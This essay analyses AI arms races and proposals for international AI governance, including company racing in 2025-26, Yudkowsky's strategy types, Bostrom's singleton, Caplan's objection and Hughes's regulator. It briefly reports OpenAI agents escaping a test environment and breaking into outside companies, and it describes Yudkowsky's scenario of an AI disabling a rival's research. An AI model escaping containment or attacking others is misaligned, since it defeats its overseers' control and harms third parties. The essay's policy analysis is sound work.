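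The political scientist James Fearon disputes that a technological lead would bring military dominance. In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people, would give no state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces, or a perfect defence against them. The defender can use decoys, move weapons unpredictably, keep systems off networks and find other means of delivery, and the attacker cannot test its plan in the real world beforehand.

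This is a serious problem for Shulman and Armstrong's scenario, in which the leading country safely disarms its rivals. A fifty-year lead in technology might let it defeat any particular decoy, but if it had never tried the whole operation, it would still be risking its cities on the first attempt. A lead could easily bring great wealth and conventional military strength without making it safe to attack a nuclear power.

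A lead may also be hard to keep. Miles Brundage, another contributor, writes that the leading AI companies are far from ready to stop skilled state hackers from stealing their work. He expects other countries to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by their computing power. If he is right, the three-year gap between the Soviet and British bombs is a poor guide to AI.

Governments could still act on a mistaken belief. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders expect the technology to do. A government that wrongly thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might attack first. Tomasik had asked in 2013 whether talking publicly about an AI arms race could help start one. He thought the danger was small, because powerful AI was already familiar from films and governments would need to understand the technology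 to restrain it.

Sarah Kreps argues that a faster, more open race might be safer. In her view, the most dangerous time is a long, uncertain period before AGI, when states can misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals usually increases risk, but they were modelling accidents, while Kreps is mainly concerned with war. Openness might well reduce the risk of war while increasing the risk of accidents. The speed she recommends is harder to accept, because it would take away time needed for safety work.

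If second place is tolerable, the race looks more like the game in which losing is worth 80. Governments would have less reason to cheat, so an agreement would be easier to keep. But they would still share the risk of an accident and might still race out of mistrust.

### The race in 2025 and 2026

Shulman and Armstrong wrote about states, but a commenter on their post asked whether a race between companies also deserved attention. By 2025, companies were doing most of the racing. Brundage gives evidence that they trade safety for speed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three leading developers, each have a policy that allows them to relax their safeguards if others do. Companies sometimes used to hold models back for many months, but now outside testers often get days or weeks with a new one.

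Better testing methods could explain some of that change. Brundage doubts they explain all of it, because companies still release products with faults they knew about or could easily have found. He cites a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users so much that OpenAI withdrew it.

Much of this race takes place inside one country, where a single national law could bind every competitor. The lead sponsors of what they call the three strongest state laws on advanced AI had just passed those laws but did not think them sufficient. In a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development are probably the only mechanism that can prevent a catastrophe, although they were appealing to the companies and not to foreign governments.

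Employees of the companies had made a similar appeal in July 2026, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi reprints the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories write that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing the whole field. The Decoder notes that they are asking for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause.

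The letter shows that many people inside the race see it much as Shulman and Armstrong did. It is weaker evidence that no company can slow down alone, since companies have an obvious interest in saying so. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also describes a case that fits the dilemma badly. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced it to pause model training. A bad enough scare can evidently outweigh the fear of falling behind, at least for a while.

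In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, because researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. Shulman and Armstrong also relied on the premise that more time could reduce the risk.

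Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators working permanently inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei noted that some agreements between companies are legally difficult without government support. Competition law is the likely obstacle, because it exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back. A country may therefore have to change its law before its companies can slow down together.

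Amodei also wants to keep the United States and its allies ahead of China by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. In the formula Δ/e from *Racing to the Precipice*, Δ is the leader's lead and e is the hostility between the two sides. A larger lead lets the leader take more safety precautions, but if the restrictions also make the sides more hostile, the added hostility cancels some of that benefit. Nobody has measured either quantity, so the formula can't be used to tell whether the restrictions would help on balance.

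Elon Musk, who endorsed the essay, thought research was unlikely to slow. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his suggestion that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. That might reduce misuse, but it would do little about an intelligence explosion, which would begin inside the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to any self-regulation by the industry and points out that Amodei's company is in the lead. A slowdown would benefit the leading company. Amodei could still be right about the danger, but this conflict of interest is a good reason for someone else to decide the pace.

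Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Both responses imply that coming second would be very bad, and in the worked example mutual care breaks down under that condition.

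In November, Amodei (2026) returned to what a single country or company can do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes principles for AI legislation and argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices. It also describes how one company's caution can spread. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them, and those companies then take more interest in these practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic also races towards superintelligence to gain this influence, and so encourages others to race. The recruiting effect does reward caution, which nothing in the worked example does. But it depends on rivals hiring from the same pool of people, and there is no obvious equivalent between the US and China.

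## How many countries would have to agree, and would it take a world authority?

The number of countries that would have to agree depends on how much harm one builder could do alone. If a single dangerous machine could kill everyone, a treaty with one country missing might fail completely. If other people and machines could contain it, most countries would be enough, or perhaps a single well-run project. Yudkowsky set out these possibilities in 2007, in his chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008).

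### Unanimous, majority and local strategies

Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if a single defector or a small group can wreck it. He thought that halting or relinquishing a technology tends to require a unanimous strategy. He called such strategies unworkable but noted that people still propose them.

A majority strategy needs most members of an existing body, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the states in the United Nations, to act. Slowing a dangerous technology would take a strategy of this kind. Yudkowsky thought such strategies sometimes work for people who have decades to spare and will give their lives to the cause. He warned that history books mostly record the movements that succeeded.

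A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to finish a particular task. Speeding up a useful technology can usually be done with a local strategy. Yudkowsky wrote that raising $100 million is hard, but vastly easier than changing world politics.

He did not think people could choose which kind would work for AI. That depends on what machines are able to do, which he compared to the speed of light as something no human decision can alter. He described four cases:

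| What a hostile AI could do | What could stop it | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| The first one cannot cause a global catastrophe alone | A majority of friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones | Majority |
| The first one cannot cause a global catastrophe alone | One friendly AI, with human institutions, can hold off any number of hostile ones | Local and fairly easy |
| The first one past some threshold of ability can wipe out humanity | If the first one past the threshold is friendly, it can keep hostile ones from appearing or doing harm | Local and extremely hard |
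| Any one can destroy humanity, even if friendly AIs try to prevent it | Nothing, because no AI can keep people from building more | Unanimous and impossible |

In the first case, ordinary law could provide much of the control needed. It might require researchers to publish how they make their machines friendly, or penalise those whose machines cause damage. Some mistakes would still occur, but the safe machines would contain them. The second case requires institutions that can reliably tell friendly AIs from hostile ones and take back any power they hand over.

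Yudkowsky expected the third case because he thought sharp jumps in machine intelligence were likely. In one of his examples, an AI works out how proteins fold three days before its rival, builds molecular machines six hours before the rival does, and uses them to disable the rival's research. Someone would therefore have to make a friendly AI on the first attempt, before anybody else built an AI to a lower standard.

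Yudkowsky thought it sensible to prepare for a sudden jump in AI capability even if it never came. Just as a bridge built for trucks will also carry cars, an AI that stays friendly through a sudden jump should stay friendly if progress is slow. This argument is reasonable for engineering but does not apply to politics. If progress turned out to be slow and a majority strategy was the right one, its supporters would need the decades that Yudkowsky himself said such movements take, and people who had spent those years only on design would be starting late.

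The local strategy also has global effects if it succeeds. One group acts without asking anyone, and its machine then limits what everyone else can build. If several groups adopt the strategy, they race one another and face all the temptations to cut corners that Shulman and Armstrong described.

Yudkowsky later lost confidence in it. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes his post of 1 April 2022, which announced that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". (Alignment means giving an AI the goals its builders intend.) The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their institute drafted its international agreement the same year. If anyone could cause the disaster, everyone would have to refrain from building the AI, and in 2008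 Yudkowsky had thought that impossible to arrange.

### Why unanimity is fragile

If 20 developers can build a dangerous machine and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of obeying a ban, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The ban would therefore be more likely to fail than to hold, even though most developers would probably obey it. A plan that needed at least 16 of the 20 to comply would have a 99.7 per cent chance of success.

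| Number of developers | All obey, if each is 95% reliable | All obey, if each is 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

Real developers do not decide independently. If each obeys partly because the others do, the chance that all 20 obey could rise from 36 per cent towards a maximum of 95 per cent. The chance falls as the period gets longer. If each developer has a 95 per cent chance of obeying in any one year, independently of the other developers and of earlier years, the chance that all 20 obey for ten years is about 1 in 28,500.

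Yudkowsky's classification leaves out an important possibility: a strategy may need everyone to comply but only a majority to agree, if that majority can enforce it. Suppose each of 20 developers has a 5 per cent chance of breaking a ban, so the chance that none does is 36 per cent. If a group of states can detect and stop nine out of ten violators, each developer's chance of getting away with it falls to 0.5 per cent, and the chance that none does rises to 90 per cent.

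A country that broke the agreement might be a major power with nuclear weapons, which would make it hard to stop. A group able to stop every state, including the strongest, would already be close to a world authority.

### Bostrom's singleton

The broadest account of such an authority is a short note by Bostrom (2005), *What is a Singleton?*, which a philosophy journal published in 2006. Bostrom used "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. The United Nations is not a singleton, because it cannot levy taxes or overrule its most powerful members.

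A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone else to thwart. Such a machine might be almost invisible in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. A singleton could also contain many independent groups with different aims, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom warned against assuming that a singleton would be rigid and inefficient like a large human bureaucracy.

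Bostrom also considers a moral code that enforces itself. The code tells its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can check on each other, outsiders gain by joining, and eventually everyone may follow it. Bostrom would count the code as a singleton if it were detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour.

This stretches the definition a long way, because a code does not make decisions, and he had to use "agency" very broadly to include it. He wanted one word for all his examples because they can all solve global coordination problems. But the word covers both a free republic and a machine tyranny, so a government that aimed only for a singleton would still have to decide which kind it wanted.

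Bostrom named four problems that a world of many independent powers might be unable to solve:

- Arms races can end in enormous destruction, and they are costly even when no war follows.
- A race to colonise space could burn up resources that everyone might have shared, according to a model by the economist Robin Hanson.
- A state, a small group or one person might gain a decisive technological lead, for instance through superintelligence, and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's wealth.
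- Competition might favour kinds of beings or societies that nobody would want, since evolution does not always move in a good direction.

The first and third bear most directly on AI. In the third, the winner might form a singleton. Bostrom argued that people could have shared the benefits more fairly by setting one up beforehand, while nobody knew who would win. This is his best argument for acting early, but it assumes that states would agree to share power while each still hoped to come first.

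The main drawback of a singleton is that its failure would affect everyone. When a single country adopts a ruinous economic system, competitors may overtake it, other states may intervene, and some of its people may leave. New technology can reach it from abroad, and its reformers can take inspiration from happier neighbours. A bad singleton would lack these outside correctives because it would have no neighbours. Bostrom suggested that a good one might maintain a variety of societies as a safeguard. He also mentioned the extra bureaucracy, and the danger that a state might try to create a singleton by force while others were strong enough to resist.

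The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom thought it more likely true than not, partly because of the long trend towards larger political units. A technological breakthrough could give one agency a lasting lead, and better surveillance, including reliable lie detection, could help it stay in control. A catastrophe might also build public support for a singleton, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. But he noted that cryptography might make strong central control harder.

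The trend is less clear than Bostrom made it look. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 today, mostly because empires broke up. International bodies did grow over the same period, but states kept the power to leave them. The hypothesis also has no date, so no number of failed attempts at world government could disprove it.

### Caplan's objection

In the last chapter of the book that Bostrom and Cirkovic edited, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a world government might be more dangerous than the problems it was meant to solve. He had posted an early extract on the blog Econlib in 2005, the same year as Bostrom's note.

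Totalitarian governments, which try to remake human nature by terror, killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. Caplan began by asking whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

Caplan thought it was largely luck that past totalitarian regimes did not last. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Communist rule in the Soviet Union and China was most secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and it softened after they died because their successors were unwilling to keep inflicting such suffering. Such a regime is therefore most vulnerable at succession, when it needs a new leader as committed as the last.

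Successors lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut off contact with the outside world, but then it misses new ideas and eventually becomes too weak to defend itself. Under a world government, officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and the government could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anybody.

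Caplan thought the remaining risk came from secret doubters inside the ruling party, so better surveillance alone would not remove it, but other new technology might. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify the doubters, and drugs that lengthen life could keep the same ruler in power almost indefinitely. He was writing about human rulers. A superintelligent machine, which Bostrom included among his possible singletons, would not grow old, and if Omohundro was right that machines would protect their goals, it would not abandon its goals either. Caplan's objection is therefore stronger against that kind of singleton than against a world republic.

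Caplan acknowledged that the evidence is thin, and counted the fall of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. North Korea also does not fit his theory well, since it has passed power from father to son twice while sharing a border with a far richer country. Either comparison with neighbours is a weaker check than he believed, or a ruling family can solve the succession problem without new technology. If the check is weak, a world government would do less harm by removing it, but tyranny would also be harder to escape everywhere.

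### What Caplan's numbers imply

Caplan gave a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall in that time, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country remains. He offered these numbers as guesses to make the debate clearer.

Caplan's estimates also imply, though he did not say so, that the chance of a single world state is at most 20 per cent, because a quarter of any larger number would exceed his overall 5 per cent. Bostrom considered a singleton more likely than not. If that is read as a forecast of a single state and combined with Caplan's 25 per cent, the danger rises above 12 per cent. The two estimates are not exactly comparable, since Bostrom set no time limit and a singleton need not be a state.

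These figures allow a rough comparison of tyranny with extinction. Suppose a world government could cut the risk of extinction from AI from 5 per cent, the median answer in the Oxford survey, to 1 per cent. On Caplan's numbers, it would also raise the risk of lasting tyranny by almost 25 percentage points. A 4-point cut in extinction risk would make this worthwhile only if tyranny was less than about a sixth as bad as extinction, and Caplan suspected that an eternity of tyranny might be worse than extinction. If the government cut extinction risk by 30 points, however, it would be worth having even if tyranny was as bad as extinction.

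Caplan accepted this logic, writing that if humanity really were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. But he thought people usually exaggerate such dangers, and he feared that "overblown doomsday worries" would become the excuse for world government. In a post on Econlib (2008), he said that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause. He was not sure that AI or any of the other threats was more likely to kill his readers than air travel. His objection is therefore most persuasive to people who share his doubts about the danger of AI.

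### Bostrom's replies

In letters responding to Caplan, which Caplan summarised in a footnote, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger was what it might later become. Bostrom's suggestion does not remove that danger. His idea of keeping varied societies inside a singleton does not remove it either, because a government that had turned bad could abolish those societies.

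Bostrom also argued that a world authority could arise without democracy. A country that made a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might use it to subjugate the rest. If so, the world could come under a single ruler even if countries refused to build a world authority, and whoever won the race would choose that ruler. Caplan thought modern communications made it very unlikely that a country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough to subjugate the others.

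Caplan's reply works well only if AI improves over years rather than days. Brundage's warning that AI companies cannot keep skilled hackers out supports him, because stolen programs would shorten any lead. But in Yudkowsky's example, six hours are enough to decide the outcome, and no spy could help the loser in that time.

In their introduction to the book, Bostrom and Cirkovic argued that a valid argument against something does not prove it is a bad idea on balance, so a person can take Caplan's warning seriously and still support certain kinds of stronger global governance. Hughes put it more bluntly in a talk that year, *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (2008), saying that government has its risks but so does anarchy.

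The editors did not say which kinds of governance would be safe. That plausibly depends on whether countries remain independent. An agency that only inspected AI projects would leave people other societies to compare with their own and to move to, and Caplan put the risk at 0.1 per cent in a world with as many countries as now.

Caplan doubted that such an agency would stay small. He argued that a world environmental agency with enough power to do its job would end up running much of its members' economic policy. The same could happen with AI, since computers are part of nearly every industry. His main example of a trade agreement that grew into something like a government was the European Union, which did acquire wide powers. But its members remain separate democracies, and Britain left in 2020, so the example supports him only in part.

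### Later criticism

Later critics have extended Caplan's argument. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, added that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere. He also thought a world government would worsen voters' ignorance of what their governments do, which is already a problem in national democracies. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing a career, still cites Caplan's chapter.

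Lerner (2018), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, criticized the argument that global threats require global government, which he thought rested on little more than repeating the word "global". In his view, separate countries are less prone to groupthink and more accountable to their citizens, and they provide a backup if one country's plan fails.

The value of a backup depends on the threat. Several countries building systems to deflect an asteroid makes everyone safer because only one system has to work, but several countries building superintelligences adds danger if a single failure kills everyone. Lerner urged people to consider each threat separately, and AI is probably an exception to his rule on this point. His concern about accountability applies to AI as much as to anything else.

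Somin had made a more useful point for AI in December 2008, in *Why We Don't Need World Government to Solve the World's Problems*. He argued that even if some problems are too big for any one nation, they don't necessarily require a world government. An agreement on AI would at first need only the countries able to build the dangerous machines. If there were only two such countries, and each had a 99 per cent chance of complying, both would comply about 98 per cent of the time.

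The number of countries that would have to agree is unlikely to stay small. Yudkowsky joked about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. He meant that more computing power lets less skilled people build an AI but does not help them make it friendly. An agreement among a few leading states might therefore gain time, but it would have to keep adding members, and companies and even individuals could eventually matter too.

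Bostrom later extended this worry in his "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world greatly strengthens preventive policing and global governance. Some people would use such technology even if doing so badly harmed them. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argued that the number of these people is not fixed, because totalitarian rule creates some of them by brutalising people until they hate humanity. If worldwide policing stopped nine in ten would-be destroyers but made them more than ten times as numerous, more of them would succeed than before.

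Ćirković's main example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist who suffered in China's Cultural Revolution invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is not evidence of how large the effect would be. Ćirković offered his ideas to add to Bostrom's, not to refute them. He wanted governments to work against totalitarian movements, and researchers to map possible technologies in advance. If researchers found that only a few lines of research were dangerous, governments could control those without watching everybody.

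## What international institutions were proposed?

In 2000, long before Ćirković suggested mapping dangerous lines of research, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted to close them off. Joy did not propose a new agency. Hughes responded to him by designing a global system of regulation, and other writers proposed treaties and agencies for the technologies that Joy had grouped with AI. Only some of their plans covered AI itself.

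### Joy's relinquishment

Joy (2000) proposed relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", after ruling out the alternatives. He thought colonising space would leave most people behind, and that the danger might follow the colonists. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had suggested a shield of tiny machines to defend the biosphere against runaway replicators, but Joy feared that the shield itself might attack living things. He thought defences against robots and engineered germs would be just as dangerous.

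His main hope came from the precedent of biological weapons, which the United States had given up developing without waiting for anyone else. These weapons take great effort to invent but are easy to copy, so an American programme might have ended up arming terrorists and hostile states. Governments then banned them in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and agreed a similar treaty on chemical weapons in 1993. This reasoning carries over to AI quite well, because software is also hard to write and easy to copy.

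Joy also recalled an attempt to put a whole technology under an international agency. In 1946 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer helped write a report proposing that states hand their nuclear weapons work over to such an agency. The United States submitted a version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations that June, but the members never adopted it. Joy cited the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought the plan's sanctions had doomed it, although Stalin would probably have refused it anyway.

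Joy knew that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because governments had developed those in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit. He wanted scientists to adopt an ethical code and have the courage to report colleagues who broke it. He also wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale. In April 2000, however, negotiators in Geneva were still trying to agree on inspections for the biological weapons treaty, and they failed fifteen months later.

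The treaty was also a weaker example than Joy suggested. Hughes pointed out that the Soviet Union and several other signatories secretly expanded their biological weapons programmes after 1972. The American decision to give up these weapons was still sensible, since a country with nuclear weapons had little need of them. AI has no such substitute, and governments want it for medicine and industry as well as for war.

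### The case against relinquishment

Ray Kurzweil, who had helped to alarm Joy, agreed that the dangers were real. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology was just the latest stage of a long trend towards smaller devices, and that many projects were pursuing it for different reasons. A broad ban, he wrote, would drive the work underground and leave terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on the expertise. It would also hold back treatments for cancer and other diseases.

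Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers give up particular designs, such as machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, but continue with the rest of the field. He liked one design in which each machine has to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server, which can withhold them. Regulators, police surveillance and technical defences would deal with people who ignored the rules.

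Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that this could work. He put the damage from viruses at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people get from computers and networks, and he expected a far stronger response to anything lethal. But programmers improved their defences over many small attacks, repairing the damage and trying again after each one, and they could not learn this way from an attack that killed everyone.

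Ralph Merkle, who designed the server scheme, argued that relinquishment would have to be unanimous, and Yudkowsky later argued the same. Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* quotes him as saying that a ban which is 99.99 per cent effective just leaves the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignore it. This is true if a handful of people can develop the technology, but if it takes the combined work of thousands, one researcher in ten thousand who carries on alone will not get far. Merkle's objection is therefore stronger against a ban on programs that one person could write than against a ban on AI that needs enormous data centres.

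The philosopher Max More was harsher in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero. Like Vinge, he expected a partial ban to hand the technology to others, whom he described as "those full of hatred", so he wanted open societies to develop it faster. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and disbelief might lose them eternity. More thought Joy had biased the argument by assuming that relinquishment would be effective and require little sacrifice.

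More's own plan also depends on the convenient assumption that moving faster helps people defend against a technology more than it raises the chance of an accident. Shulman and Armstrong later argued that this may not hold for AI, because the country in the lead might be the one that has the accident.

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid thought that Joy had left society out of his forecast. They recalled 1950s predictions of a nuclear power plant in every home. Protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and non-proliferation treaties had since slowed nuclear power to a crawl. Consumers were already boycotting genetically modified food, and Brown and Duguid expected similar pressures on other technologies.

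Brown and Duguid called worries about robots premature because no machine came close to the learning ability or common sense of a five-year-old. That was a fair description in 2000 but is a poor guide to the 2020s. Their history of nuclear power also supports Joy more than they intended. Nuclear power slowed down because people who took its dangers seriously organised protests, wrote regulations and negotiated treaties. Brown and Duguid accepted that a warning can help to prevent what it predicts, and complained that Joy had thought little about how to respond to his own warning.

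### Hughes's global regulator

Hughes shared Joy's fears but thought that governments could not and would not impose a ban. They would not give up cures for disease, new sources of energy and cleaner industry, and they would need the technology for defence. Scientists barred from working on smallpox cannot improve the vaccine, and a state that had renounced robotics could not prepare for an enemy's robots. Better technology might also reduce natural dangers such as epidemics and asteroids. Hughes suggested that, over several decades, renouncing technology might be riskier than continuing to develop it.

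He wrote that a complete ban on dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, had never been politically feasible. This draws too broad a lesson from history, because the treaties on biological and chemical weapons ban the weapons but leave the underlying science legal. Governments could in principle ban superintelligence and keep less capable AI if they could distinguish the two, but in 2007 nobody knew how.

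Hughes also thought voluntary restraint by scientists, companies or individual states acting alone was inadequate. He welcomed professional codes as first steps that could delay the technology's spread, especially if the leading countries also limited exports, but he thought it would eventually reach people who had not agreed to any restraint. He concluded that only transnational agencies with powers to verify and enforce would be adequate.

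#### The nuclear model

The closest model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Countries may use nuclear power, and the agency's inspectors check that they are not using it as cover for a weapons programme. Hughes wanted the same combination of permission and inspection for AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. He admitted that agencies like the IAEA had made only slight progress.

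The main weakness of agencies like the IAEA is enforcement. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto action. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year, and tested a bomb in October 2006, ten months before Hughes's chapter came out. Hughes also noted that neither the United States nor Russia had ever agreed to "anytime, anywhere" inspections of its nuclear facilities.

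Under the nuclear treaty, countries also received help with civilian nuclear power in return for admitting inspectors. Hughes wanted a "safe and equitable diffusion" of the new technologies, which might have been the basis for a similar bargain. But he did not specify who would share what, and poorer countries would surely want to know that before signing.

#### Sanctions and force

In Hughes's scheme, each state would police its own laboratories and companies, and transnational agencies would check that it did. A state that failed to comply would face penalties ranging "from economic sanctions to military force".

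His working example of the milder penalties was agreements on copyright and patents. These require governments to stop domestic firms from copying protected work, and governments that fail to do so can face international sanctions. The agreements benefit from owners who lose money to copying and complain loudly. An AI project that slightly raised the risk of catastrophe for everyone would leave nobody with such a clear loss to report.

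Hughes's example for stronger action was the Genocide Convention, which he conceded had done little for the people of Darfur in Sudan. Force would be even less plausible against a nuclear power, and some of the countries best placed to build dangerous AI were nuclear powers. Hughes also did not explain who would vote on sanctions or whether anyone could veto them. He described what a regulator should do in much more detail than how governments would run it.

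Hughes understood how such bodies can fail. Critics of the Codex Alimentarius, the UN food-standards body, complained that it consulted company representatives far more than public health advocates. Governments also tend to settle for minimal rules because negotiations are slow, contentious and expensive. Trade law was another obstacle. When Hughes was writing, the World Trade Organization was finalising a ruling that the European Union could not restrict genetically modified crops without proof that they were unsafe. Under the same standard, a country might have to prove that an AI product was dangerous before refusing to import it.

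### What happened to the biological weapons protocol

In explaining why states resist inspection, Hughes mistakenly wrote that in 2001 the Bush administration "withdrew the United States from the BWC", the Biological Weapons Convention. The administration rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the convention, but the country remained a member.

Negotiators had been working on the protocol since 1995. According to NTI, a US nonprofit organisation concerned with weapons of mass destruction, it had three parts. States would declare facilities that could serve both peaceful and military purposes, inspectors would routinely visit them, and any member could request an investigation of a suspect site at short notice.

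On 25 July 2001 the US ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that his government could not accept the draft protocol "even with changes". He argued that inspections might expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories, while a country with a hidden programme could keep it in facilities it was not obliged to declare (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). A government review had found 37 problems with the draft.

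The U.S. State Department's spokesman said the same day that the country was a party to the convention and would remain one (U.S. State Department, *U.S. Sees "Significant Risks" in Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). Mahley also told reporters that the ban still bound all 143 member states (U.S. State Department, 2001).

An official quoted by Whitehair and Brugger said the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the protocol. Secretary of State Colin Powell claimed that the previous administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol. In other disputes, several developing countries wanted more technology transfers in return for accepting inspections, and some delegations used the talks to attack richer states' export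 controls.

The correction changes what the episode implies for AI. The United States stayed in the convention and kept the ban, but refused inspectors. If it had left, Hughes could have concluded that powerful states will not accept even a ban. Its actual choice suggests that a treaty forbidding dangerous AI may be much easier to obtain than an agency that can inspect laboratories, and governments might sign such a treaty partly to avoid inspection.

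### Research, money and openness

Hughes wanted national and transnational authorities to review some research before publication and remove dangerous details. The United States had created an advisory board on biosecurity in 2004, but its measures applied only to federally funded facilities. Hughes wanted review to cover private, academic and government researchers in every country.

In 2005, scientists published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus online. Joy and Kurzweil, who were on opposite sides of the relinquishment debate, jointly condemned the decision in the *New York Times* and called for international agreements to limit such publications.

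Dangerous AI research is harder for a reviewer to recognise than a dangerous virus genome, which is close to a recipe. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of the powerful language systems of the 2020s, was mainly about machine translation, so a reviewer looking for threats to humanity would almost certainly have approved it.

Hughes also argued that the market would not pay for enough safety research, because preventing "a hypothetical apocalypse" is not an attractive investment. The American Bioshield programme had offered drug companies billions of dollars to develop vaccines against biological weapons, but the companies still did not expect enough profit. He thought antivirus software was an exception, and perhaps a model for AI, since people buy it to protect their own machines.

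He therefore wanted national and international funds for safe designs and defences, funded partly by a targeted tax on firms that profit from risky technologies. He wanted to avoid another Price-Anderson Act, the 1950s US law that backed nuclear plants with half a billion dollars of public insurance and did not make their owners plan for the waste. The tax is one of his better ideas because it needs less trust between states than inspection does. A country could introduce the tax alone, although its companies would complain about untaxed foreign competitors. The tax would not by itself make anyone adopt the safer designs.

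For AI, he hoped researchers could build in secure constraints and failsafes. He had little faith in moral rules like Isaac Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics", which put human welfare and obedience to humans above a robot's own interests. He expected such rules to work about as well on a machine that can learn and change as moral education does on people.

Finally, Hughes thought effective control required open and democratic societies. In such societies, trade unions, campaigners and independent advisers can notice a danger and raise the alarm, whereas the citizens of an authoritarian state cannot organise even when they see a suspicious pattern of disease. In 1979, for example, anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

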